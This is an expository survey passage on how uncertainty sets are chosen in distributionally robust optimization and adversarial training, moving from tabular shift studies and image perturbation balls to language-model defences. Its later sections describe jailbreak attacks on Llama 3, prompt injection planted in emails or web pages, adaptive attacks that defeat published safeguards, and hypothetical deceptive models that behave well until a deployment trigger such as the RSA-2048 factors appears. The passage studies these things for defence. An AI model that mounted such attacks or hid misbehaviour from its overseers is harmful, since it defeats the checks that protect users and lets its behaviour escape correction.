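$$r = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}$$

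where β is the accepted probability of missing the true distribution and *m* is how many numbers describe each case. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on *m* and on how often the true distribution produces extreme values, which the designer doesn't know. With two numbers per case, halving the radius takes four times as much data. With ten it takes 1,024 times as much, and the retailer recorded 368 features per customer.

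Designers can usually use a smaller ball. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) observes that covering the true distribution is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. Lam tested divergence balls meant to give 95 per cent confidence by simulating a newsvendor's problem 1,000 times with 30 samples each. The range of expected losses over the ball contained the true value in 99.6 per cent of runs with five categories, and in practically all of them with ten or more. The balls were larger than necessary because they allow for errors in all *k* − 1 independent shares, while the newsvendor needs only the expected loss. When Lam set the degrees of freedom to 1, the coverage was between 94 and 96 per cent.

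Lam's smaller balls have less than a 95 per cent chance of containing the true distribution, and when the data are continuous they may have no chance. They are still useful because they give the right margin of error for the loss. But such a set is a way to calculate a margin rather than a description of what might happen, and the margin applies to the population that supplied the data.

### Minorities that nobody has named

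To protect against real shifts, a designer needs some other basis for the size of the set. One option is to decide how small a group the system must still serve well. If that smallest share is α, the *density-ratio set* contains every distribution that gives no case more than 1/α times its original weight:

$$\mathcal{U}_\alpha = \left\{\, Q : q(\xi) \le \frac{p(\xi)}{\alpha} \ \text{ for every } \xi \,\right\}$$

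With α at 0.1, no case can count more than ten times. Consider any subgroup that makes up a share *s* of the population, with *s* at least α. The population is a mixture of this subgroup and everyone else, so

$$p(\xi) = s\,q_{\text{group}}(\xi) + (1-s)\,q_{\text{rest}}(\xi) \;\ge\; s\,q_{\text{group}}(\xi)$$

Dividing by *s* shows that the subgroup's own distribution never exceeds p/s, which is at most p/α, so the distribution belongs to the set. The worst loss over the set is therefore an upper bound on the average loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of cases, including subgroups nobody has identified. The worst distribution puts all its weight on the cases with the highest losses, so with α at 0.1 the worst-case loss is the mean loss over the worst tenth of cases.

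*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses DRO in this way for minorities that the developer can't identify because the data have no demographic labels. The paper is about services that retrain on their own users' data, such as autocomplete. Average-case training fits the majority best, so minority users get worse suggestions and some leave. The next round of training data then contains fewer of them, and the service gets even worse for those who remain. Keeping the worst-case loss low in every round is meant to prevent this. The paper's standard of fairness comes from Rawls, the philosopher who defended maximin.

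They worked with a divergence ball, which protects the same subgroups if its radius is big enough. For the chi-squared divergence, a radius of 1/α − 1 is enough. When α is 0.1, that radius is 9, whereas the 95 per cent confidence radius for the 1,000 cases above is 0.0038. The larger ball includes the place where the minority makes up 30 per cent, since that only triples the weight of minority cases. It does not shrink as data accumulate, because its size depends on which minorities someone decides are too small to protect.

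The bound can be very loose. The example model makes 85 errors in 1,000 cases. The worst tenth is 100 cases and includes all 85 errors, so the worst-case error rate is 85 per cent, although the minority's error rate is only 40 per cent. The people in the worst tenth have nothing in common except that the model got most of their cases wrong.

### When the worst case selects the ordinary classifier

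This looseness has an odd consequence when the designer uses the worst case to choose between two models, such as the example model, A, and a model B that makes slightly more errors overall but spreads them evenly.

| | Error, minority (10%) | Error, others (90%) | Average error | Error, worst tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 5% | 8.5% | 85% |
| Model B | 9% | 9% | 9% | 90% |

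Anyone worried about the minority would choose B. The density-ratio set favours A, as does average-case training. The last column is each model's average error multiplied by ten.

Hu, Niu and colleagues proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018) that this happens with divergence balls in general. A classifier is either right or wrong about each case, so the worst distribution shifts as much weight as the radius allows from right answers to wrong ones. How much it can shift depends on how many answers are wrong, not on which ones. The worst-case error rate therefore rises with the ordinary error rate, and the same classifier minimizes both. The exception is when the radius is so large that the worst-case error reaches 100 per cent, because the method then can't distinguish between classifiers.

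Because the error rate changes in jumps, developers in practice minimize a smooth substitute that also penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it is. Hu and colleagues therefore proved two further theorems, which cover the most widely used substitutes. According to one, if the training distribution is known perfectly and the model is flexible enough to represent any classifier, DRO arrives at the classifier that makes the fewest errors on that distribution, as ordinary training would.

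The other theorem covers finite data and limited models. If DRO training settles on a model, ordinary training could settle on the same model by using a steeper loss function, one that reacts more strongly to the worst mistakes. A steeper loss can change what a limited model learns, and it may help a minority whose losses are high. But it also makes the model more sensitive to outliers such as mislabelled cases, and nothing guarantees that it protects against the shift the designer had in mind. The theorem is less damaging to DRO when models predict quantities such as prices, because developers often train and test these models with the same loss. A steeper loss may then make the model more robust, though outliers remain a danger.

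Hu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the error rate and partly to a set that is too flexible because it can reweight each case separately. They propose building assumptions about the shift into the set. If the worst distribution has to give all minority cases the same weight, it can no longer put extra weight on the errors alone, and the worst cases for A and B become 40 and 9 per cent. Sagawa and colleagues' sets of named groups work in the same way, but they require someone to supply the groups.

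### Tests on real shifts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined whether any of these sets resembles the shifts that systems meet in practice, using tables of US census and traffic data. They trained models on data from one place or period, tested them on data from another, and worked out why accuracy fell.

For this they used a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Write L_P(x) for the average loss on cases with input *x* in the training population, L_Q(x) for the same in the new population, and *S* for a distribution over inputs that are common in both. The change in loss then splits into three parts:

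$$R_Q - R_P = \left(\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[L_P]\right) + \left(\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]\right) + \left(\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]\right)$$

The middle part holds the inputs fixed and changes only the relation between inputs and outcomes, so it measures concept shift. The outer parts measure covariate shift.

Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of populations, and concept shift was the main cause in 80 per cent of them. One model, trained on data from 20,000 Californians, predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 81.7 per cent in California and 71.4 per cent in Puerto Rico, and concept shift explained 89 per cent of the drop. The data did not include people's command of English, which affects earnings differently in the two places. When Liu and colleagues added that variable, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose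 to 79.7 per cent.

Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations and found that the methods' ranking changed from one shift to another. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive but still lost a good deal of accuracy, and the DRO methods' results varied widely with their settings. Earlier benchmarks had focused on covariate shift, and some of their findings did not hold under concept shift.

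In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong, one of the researchers, gives more detail from an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. The type of model mattered far more than the ambiguity set, whose effect was inconsistent across prediction tasks. How the developer chose the settings also mattered a lot. DRO did not reliably improve accuracy even in the worst-served state, which is close to what it is designed to do. The worst-case distributions also didn't match real ones. A DRO model trained on California did badly on its own worst-case distribution, but no actual state looked like that distribution. When Namkoong's group trained other models directly on such a distribution in one test, accuracy improved in the worst of 50 states but dropped a lot across the states as a whole.

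Namkoong argues that researchers choose ambiguity sets arbitrarily, mainly for "mathematical convenience", and leave the details to the modeller. The evidence supports this for tabular data. It may carry over less well to images and text, where, as Liu and colleagues note, the input usually contains most of what a person needs to give the right answer. Missing variables like English proficiency, which they suspect cause much of the concept shift, matter less there.

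### Building the set from the expected shift

Namkoong proposes studying how distributions differ in a given task and building the set from those differences. In one of his examples, a model trained in Nebraska predicts who has public health insurance in Louisiana. The relation between income and coverage differed most between the two states, so his group tried DRO with a set that allowed only a few chosen relations to change. Accuracy varied a great deal with the variables they chose, so this kind of set can make a difference if the designer chooses well. But a designer learns that income is the right variable by looking at data from Louisiana, and someone who has such data can also use them directly. Liu and colleagues found that even a small amount of data from the target population "goes a long way" when used to choose between models.

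Knowledge of the field can sometimes stand in for data from the new population. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, consider a model that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, a laboratory result, and whether a doctor ordered the test at all. The order is itself a clue, because doctors test people who seem ill. If a hospital changes its testing policy, the clue changes its meaning. They describe the new policy with two numbers:

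$$\Pr\nolimits_{\delta}(\text{test}\mid \text{age}, Y) = \sigma\big(\eta(\text{age},Y) + \delta_1 Y + \delta_0(1-Y)\big)$$

*Y* is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. η is the log-odds of a test under the old policy, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. δ₁ and δ₀ raise or lower the log-odds for sick and healthy patients, respectively. If doctors used to test 20 per cent of healthy patients, setting δ₀ to 1 raises that to about 40 per cent. The uncertainty set consists of all pairs of δ₁ and δ₀ up to a chosen size, and the method searches it for the policy under which the model does worst.

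The advantage is that a doctor can look at the worst case and judge whether it could happen. With no limit on the two numbers, the worst policy tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues show that a set defined by subpopulations can be equally absurd, using a similar example in which the worst 20 per cent of cases, chosen separately for each kind of patient, also correspond to testing only the healthy. A divergence ball around the whole distribution may also be too conservative. Their method evaluates a finished model and does not train a new one. Someone must also know which policies might change and by how much, and the method can't represent a change in anything that wasn't recorded.

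Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, try to include realistic cases that are missing from the recorded data. They object that Wasserstein balls, which can contain new cases, lead to problems too hard to solve exactly for neural networks. The usual approximations let in distributions that look nothing like the data. They instead train a generative model, a program that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Their set contains every distribution the generator can produce while its error in reconstructing the real data stays below a budget ε. Training alternates between adjusting the generator, within that budget, to produce data on which the predictor does badly, and improving the predictor on those data.

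Wen and Yang prove that the budget also limits a form of KL divergence. This form heavily penalizes a generator for leaving out cases found in the real data, but it does not prevent the generator from adding new ones. On forecasting and image-classification tasks, their method did better on shifted data than earlier DRO methods that use generative models. The realism comes from the generator, so the set can include only the kinds of novelty that the generator can produce from its training data. A generator trained on the retailer's customers from before October 2012 would have had no example of a "buy one, get two free" offer. The budget ε replaces the radius, but a designer who wants to fix it before deployment still has to decide how much the future might differ from the training data.

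## Adversarial training and the choice of allowed perturbations

Adversarial training grew out of the discovery that very small changes to familiar data can cause errors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a neural network give a wrong answer of their choosing. They succeeded with every image they tried, and people could hardly tell the altered images from the originals. One network classified a whole set of altered photographs as ostriches. The researchers named such inputs *adversarial examples*.

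Random noise does not have this effect. One of their small networks for reading handwritten digits misread every image after a targeted change with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, but made no mistakes under random noise of size 0.1. A developer who tested the network with typical noise would have found nothing wrong. Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different data, so an attacker did not necessarily need access to the network under attack.

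### The norm ball

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues built this kind of search into training. They allowed any change in a *norm ball*, which contains every change up to a certain size ε, and they measured size by the largest change to any single value:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\, a : \max_i |a_i| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Each image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. They set ε to 8, about 3 per cent of the range, and 8/255 became the usual limit. Training then repeats the following steps.

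1. Take a training image and shift every colour value by a random amount within the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each colour value whether raising or lowering it makes the network's answer worse.
3. Move every value by 2 in the harmful direction, then pull back any value that is now more than 8 from where it started.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
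5. Adjust the network so that its loss on the altered image falls, keeping the original label.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π pulls the image back into the ball. Steps 1 to 4 are the inner search for the maximum, and step 5 is the outer minimization.

The guarantee holds only if the search finds the worst change, and a search that follows gradients can stop at a weaker one. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points in the balls around several images. The losses it reached were close together, which they took as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They admitted that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

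The best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 45.8 per cent of images altered by the strongest search. The same design reached 95.2 per cent on unaltered images after ordinary training. Networks that were too small for the task gave the same answer to every image when trained against the strong search, like the sine program that always returns 0. The ball also has a maximum useful size. An attacker who may change each value by more than half its range can turn any image a uniform grey, and every classifier then fails.

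The ball's shape matters at least as much as its size. Compare two changes to a CIFAR-10 image, measured in three common ways.

| | Largest change to one value | Straight-line distance | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values shifted by 8 | 8 | 443 | 24,576 |
| One black pixel turned white | 255 | 442 | 765 |

The first change is faint noise over the whole picture, just inside the ball. The second is a single white speck, about 32 times too large for the ball. The two are equal in straight-line distance, and the speck is smaller by a factor of 32 in total change. A developer who picks one of these measures has therefore decided, before choosing a radius, whether the network will train on specks or on noise.

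### A toy game and real attackers

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains why researchers adopted the ball. Scoring a classifier on altered images requires the right label for each one, and human labelling is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the altered image keeps the original's label, and a computer can do the scoring. By this reasoning, ε should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows, and the change need not be invisible. Limiting the largest change to any one pixel suits digits and photographs because an attacker can't concentrate the whole change in a few pixels and turn a 3 into a 7. Norms are also convenient to program and to study mathematically, and a shared rule let many research groups compare their defences.

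Goodfellow, who had worked on the 2013 discovery, called the result a "toy game". He had hoped that some simple method would win it and also work on inputs that are hard to score. Instead, the best defences optimized the score directly and failed outside the ball. *Certified* defences, which come with a mathematical proof, also failed outside the ball, because each proof covers one particular ball.

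Goodfellow also co-wrote a broader critique, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which examines what constrains attackers in practice. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable but can crop the picture. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can design the image from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition doesn't have to preserve anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Researchers often cited a subtly altered stop sign that fools self-driving cars, but a vandal could knock the sign over instead, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

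Nobody had managed to break the 2017 digit-reading network within the ball of perturbations it was trained on. Under a looser rule, which let the attacker change background pixels by any amount provided the digit stayed legible, the network's accuracy fell to zero. A bigger ball would not have solved this, because the legible images don't form a ball. Any ball large enough to contain them would also contain pictures of other digits.

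Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker can submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training made this easier on CIFAR-10, where the error rate on unaltered images rose from 4.8 to 12.7 per cent. Whether adversarial training is worth the extra errors depends on how often attacks occur. In Goodfellow's example of two models for a larger image dataset, the defended model was the better choice only if at least 7.1 per cent of inputs were attacks of the assumed kind.

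These criticisms are convincing about security, but the ball can still be useful for studying how networks learn, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge.

### When defences conflict

Developers could respond by training against several kinds of change at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this can be impossible. In their example, a classifier has to work out a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, from one strong clue and many weak ones:

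$$x_0 = y \ \text{ with probability } p_0, \text{ otherwise } -y, \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and η is 0.02. Each clue alone is almost useless, but their sum averages 200 for one label and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 98 per cent of the time.

One attacker may change every value by up to 2η, or 0.04. This barely changes the strong clue, but it can move the sum by 400, which reverses what the weak clues indicate. Another attacker may change the values by a total of 2, which is enough to flip the strong clue but has almost no effect on the sum. A classifier that relies on the strong clue resists the first attacker, and one that relies on the sum resists the second.

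No classifier can resist both attacks. After the first attack, a positive case has a strong clue that usually indicates +1 and weak clues that lean towards −1. A negative case after the second attack has the same distribution, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, the classifier's error rate is at least one half, which is no better than always answering +1. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are far more complicated and that the proof need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

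Their experiments showed a severe conflict in digits and a milder one in photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, they allowed the attacker either to change each value by up to 4 or to make a total change of up to 2,000. A network trained only against the first kind of change had an accuracy of 71.0 per cent under it, but 16.4 per cent when the attacker could pick either kind for each image. Training on whichever change was worse for each image raised the second figure to 61.1 per cent, compared with the 66.2 per cent that would have been possible with no conflict. On the digits, training against three norm balls at once gave an accuracy of only about 50 per cent, while a network that faced only the largest-change attack kept about 91 per cent.

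Part of the problem with the digits was the search for damaging changes. The network had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Below that threshold the gradient is zero, so a search that follows gradients had no direction to move in and stopped. Attacks that don't use gradients found the damaging changes easily. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. The set of allowed perturbations included these changes, but the network was never trained on them.

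Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, looked for such conflicts in larger photographs of 100 kinds of object. They used 32 attacks, covering five types of change at various strengths. One type was elastic deformation, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber. Training against strong elastic deformations made networks better at resisting them but worse at resisting all four other types. Kang and colleagues also showed that a tester can make one type of attack seem stronger than another by choosing which range of strengths to test. They therefore recommended testing many types over wide and comparable ranges.

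### Larger sets of image changes

The simplest larger set is a union of several smaller ones, as in the experiments of Tramèr and Boneh. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change, and the set still omits mixtures. When they let the attacker combine a little noise with a little rotation, each scaled down so that together they used up a single allowance, the accuracy of a network trained on the union fell from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent on digits and from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell much less when the attacker mixed changes from two norm balls, as they had predicted from their theory for roughly linear models.

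Another approach replaces pixel-based distances with one that approximates how different two images look to people. In a 2021 result, a network trained on the worst changes within such a *perceptual* ball also resisted noise, recolouring and spatial distortion, although its training had not included these as separate attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the perceptual ball already contained a large portion of those attacks. The network had been trained against changes at least as strong, so the test gave little evidence about attacks from outside the set. A perceptual ball also doesn't address the objection that many attackers don't care how their images look.

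Dai and colleagues reserve the word *unforeseen* for an attacker whose set of changes *T* strictly contains the set *S* used in training. They then bound how much worse the larger set can be. Split the network into a part *h* that turns an image into a list of features and a part that classifies those features. Under mild conditions,

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert\Big]$$

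*L* is the average worst-case loss over each set. The constants ρ and σ limit how fast the loss and the final classification can change, so if no attack in *T* moves the features far, none can add much loss.

The developer cannot compute the right-hand side without knowing *T*. Dai and colleagues therefore assume a function that converts the movement of features over *S* into a limit on their movement over *T*, and penalize movement over *S* during training. In their tests, this improved accuracy against larger attacks. But the function depends on *T*, and the limit can be infinite if the attack is different enough. The bound therefore identifies a property of a network that helps against unforeseen attacks, but the developer must still assume how much those attacks can differ from *S*.

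These image experiments all date from 2022 or earlier. Image networks still have the underlying weakness, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates. The recent results most relevant to the choice of uncertainty set come from language models.

### From pixels to activations

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A token can't be changed by a small amount, so methods that search in small steps along a gradient can't generate attacks on text directly (*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, 2024). But the model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and every later layer computes further lists, called activations. Researchers can perturb these numbers much as they perturbed pixels. When they perturb the later activations, the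 method is called *latent adversarial training*. It resembles a proposal from alignment theory called relaxed adversarial training.

Perturbing activations spares developers from having to imagine the text that will cause a failure. Whatever an attacker types has to pass through the model's activations, so a model that behaves well under all moderate changes to them might also withstand texts that nobody foresaw. But it is hard to tell what the set of allowed perturbations contains. A doctor can judge whether a hospital might adopt a certain testing policy, and anyone can see whether a digit is legible, but a shifted activation may correspond to no text at all. The set can include many activations that no prompt could produce and still miss some that real prompts do produce.

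Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested how well this works. They attacked versions of Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, using five methods designed to elicit harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which an attack succeeded.

| Training | Four kinds of attack | Fifth kind | Any of the five |
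|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 30–99 | 98 | 100 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 0–13 | 88 | 88 |
| Perturbed later activations | 0–15 | 94 | 94 |
| Perturbed embeddings, more varied prompts | 0–8 | 32 | 36 |

Anyone who had tested only the first four kinds would have thought the second and third models fairly safe.

A larger radius could not have helped the model with perturbed embeddings, because its radius was already infinite. Only the number of search steps limited the perturbations. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues blame the other half of the objective, the average over training examples. The search started from too few prompts, so although it thoroughly explored the neighbourhood of each one, it never reached many ordinary ways of phrasing a request. They used a generative model to write up to 16 new prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours. In one experiment, increasing the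 number of prompts per behaviour from one to 16 cut the success rate of the fifth attack from 54 to 22 per cent.

The new training prompts were produced with the same technique as the fifth attack. The harmful requests in the test were separate, but the kind of attack was no longer new to the model. The drop from 88 to 32 per cent shows that a model can learn to resist a kind of attack once someone has put it in the training set, but it is weaker evidence that the model would resist a sixth kind. The model's helpfulness score also fell from 0.66 to 0.46, about as much as with perturbed embeddings alone.

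### Attacks chosen after the defence

In the minimax formula the minimum is outside the maximum, so the defender commits to a system first and the attacker then looks for whatever hurts it most. Goodfellow considered this order the main reason the problem was unsolved. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. A test with a fixed list of attacks makes the attacker move first, since somebody wrote the list without knowing the defence.

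Published defences for language models have mostly done well against attacks fixed in advance and badly against attacks adapted to them. None of the 12 defences that Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin examined in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) held up against strong adaptive attacks. Training an attacking model alongside the defending one helps but does not remove the difference. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), a model trained this way resisted adaptive attacks better than the models it was compared with, but those attacks still generally succeeded more often than prompts fixed in advance.

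*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes new tests of several safeguards that their developers had evaluated against the attacks available at the time. In the new tests, the attacker knows which defence it faces. The study presents this as a harder test than the original ones, and explicitly not as a correction of them.

The most encouraging result so far, from October 2026, concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) started from an earlier defence that trained models on injections built from fixed templates. On an eight-billion-parameter model, attacks from a standard list got past that defence in about 2 per cent of cases, while adaptive attacks did so in 85 to 95 per cent.

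The new method makes two changes. First, it brings back the inner search of 2017, adapted to text. For each training example, one language model proposes injections, the model in training responds, and another language model scores how far each attempt succeeded. After up to 240 attempts, the model in training learns from the strongest injection found. Second, it changes the anchor that keeps a defended model from losing its general abilities. The earlier method held the model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the attacked input, which is the behaviour that needs to change. The new method instead uses the undefended model's behaviour on the same input with the injection removed.

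After training, three kinds of adaptive attack that Chen, Peng and colleagues had held out succeeded in 7 to 12 per cent of cases. A larger model trained on the saved injections did about as well, with attacks succeeding in 2 to 13 per cent of cases. The defended models scored about the same as the undefended ones on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, so adversarial training need not reduce ordinary accuracy as much as it did with images in 2017.

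This is evidence that training on a strong search can protect against attacks the search never produced. But two of the three test attacks are similar to the one used in training, since they are also searches in which a language model refines its attempts. The third trains its own attacking model and did no better. In a test with agents that use tools, attackers who could make 800 attempts per task still succeeded in 7 of 80 tasks, compared with 63 under the earlier defence. An attacker needs only one success and may be able to reuse it.

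Chen, Peng and colleagues also set limits on the search beforehand. They assume that the user is honest and that the agent can distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Their main tests leave out attackers who can read the model's weights, although they report some improvement against those attackers too.

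## Alignment theory and guarantees over all inputs

Chen, Peng and colleagues could limit their search because they had in mind an attacker who plants text for an AI agent to read. Some alignment researchers want a guarantee without such limits, because they worry about systems capable enough to cause irreversible harm. They want those systems never to do certain things, whatever input they receive.

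### Failures that must not happen even once

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first posted in 2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a *catastrophe* as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Average-case training cannot reliably prevent such events, because a model with an excellent mean loss may still fail once in a million cases, or only on inputs that its training data lacked.

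Christiano hopes that developers can rule out what he calls *malign* failures in the worst case. In these, a system remains competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. He thinks it neither necessary nor possible to do the same for *benign* failures, in which a system meets something new and blunders. His set of inputs is therefore very wide, but his loss counts only malign failures.

In his model, an agent produces a *transcript* of what it observed and did. During training, the developer can ask an *oracle*, such as a human reviewer, whether any transcript is catastrophic, including transcripts of events that never took place. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to ask. If the oracle could answer unlimited questions, the developer could run the agent in every possible environment, penalize each catastrophe, and repeat until none remained. A competent learner would eventually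 reach that point, but the search would take exponentially long.

Christiano has suggested three ways to make the problem manageable. One is adversarial training, in which a second model plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. If it can't, the developer hopes that the real world can't either. Christiano gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the *N*th kind of failure. The thirtieth then takes 34 years, but a thousand deployed copies of the system would run into ten more kinds than a single copy would in the same time.

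Another technique is verification, which means proving that no input leads to a catastrophe. This is extremely hard for large networks, and somebody has to write down what the proof should establish. The last is transparency, which means looking inside the model. Christiano argues that training makes a model intelligent only in the parts that training uses. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it would have to use parts that also run on the training data, where an inspector might find them. He was hopeful about combining these techniques, but also thought that the difficulty of worst-case guarantees was one of the most likely reasons that aligning machine learning systems might prove impossible.

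His essay *Handling adversarial errors* adds a reason about the timing of mistakes. Learning theory can often limit how many mistakes a learner makes in total, but it gives little information about when they happen. Suppose a learner is asked whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. The trainer asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the original answer if all three answers are consistent. The trainer then picks one half at random and repeats this until a single number remains, which a person can check. A learner that never errs gives the right answer, but one whose only misconception is that 1 is prime gives the wrong answer every time, and the trainer has a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the number 1 and finding the mistake.

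Christiano takes a breakdown like this as a sign that a training scheme has a flaw, even if no enemy is choosing when the error happens. He also describes two ways errors could come at the worst time, and calls both outlandish. Training might select a model that performs well only to survive selection, and that behaves differently once it has other ways to survive. Or a learner might give some credence to the idea that its world is a simulation about to change, which ordinary observations cannot refute.

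### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Ordinary testing gives a weak guarantee even under ideal conditions. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 essay, Evan Hubinger considers a model that behaves acceptably in each of *n* tests and then faces *m* cases in use, drawn from exactly the same distribution. If every possible failure rate was equally likely at the outset, the chance of at least one failure in use is

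$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1 per cent over a thousand uses and about 50 per cent over a million. The calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish a test from real use.

A deceptive model would try to detect whether it is in training or deployment. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A model could behave well until its input contains those factors. An adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour in training, but somebody may well publish the factors while the model is in use. The date would be a simpler signal of deployment.

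*Relaxed adversarial training* lets the adversary describe such a situation without producing it. The description, which Christiano calls a *pseudo-input*, might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, such as a person who can consult the model and tools for inspecting it, then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description. Christiano wants it to be easy for the adversary to find a description that exposes unacceptable behavior, if there is one, and easy enough for a good model to pass on every description. The second requirement excludes a description such as "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", because any input that fits it would cause the failure by definition.

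Hubinger thought it unnatural to sort descriptions into permitted and forbidden ones, so he weighted them by probability. In his version, the penalty for a model *M* is

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\Pr\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot\Pr\big(M\text{ behaves unacceptably on }x \,\big|\, \alpha(x)\big)$$

where *x* is an input the model meets in use and α is a description that may or may not fit it. A description that fits one input in a million and always leads to failure contributes 0.000001. One that fits one input in a hundred and leads to failure once in a thousand times contributes ten times as much. The adversary may now even propose "inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably", but then the overseer has to estimate how common those are, which was the original problem.

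The worst case therefore depends on probabilities again, and the overseer must know a lot about the conditions of use. Hubinger concludes that the scheme depends above all on transparency. There must be a model that performs well, behaves acceptably, and allows the overseer to verify that it does, and these requirements must not make the model much harder to find.

When a guarantee must hold over all inputs, the designer's main choice is what to count as unacceptable. Christiano sets two conditions for the definition. A model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward should be good enough, which favours a broad definition of the unacceptable. Requiring acceptable behaviour also shouldn't make the task much harder, which favours a narrow one. Hubinger counts honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest as acceptable, but would exclude behaviour such as deceiving the overseer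 and resisting correction.

Leaving a behavior out of the definition of unacceptable behavior has the same effect as leaving a scenario out of an uncertainty set. If the definition covers lies but not silence about a known danger, the adversary gains nothing by finding cases where the model stays silent, and training will not remove that behavior.

### The injury classifier

In 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an alignment organization, tested adversarial training on a made-up catastrophe. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, they gave a language model three sentences from a fan fiction story and had it write the next one, which was not allowed to introduce a physical injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, estimated whether a sentence introduced an injury and rejected the suspicious ones.

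The team hired contractors to label sentences as injurious, not injurious or "unsure", and treated "unsure" as injurious as a precaution. Attackers could write any text and did not have to stay within a norm ball around an existing one. They first wrote examples by hand, which another language model paraphrased. Later they used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

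The table gives the average time an attacker needed to get one injurious sentence past the classifier.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary story text. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences. Both missed so few because the team set a very strict threshold, at which the final classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers hardly noticed these rejections because the story model could generate another sentence.

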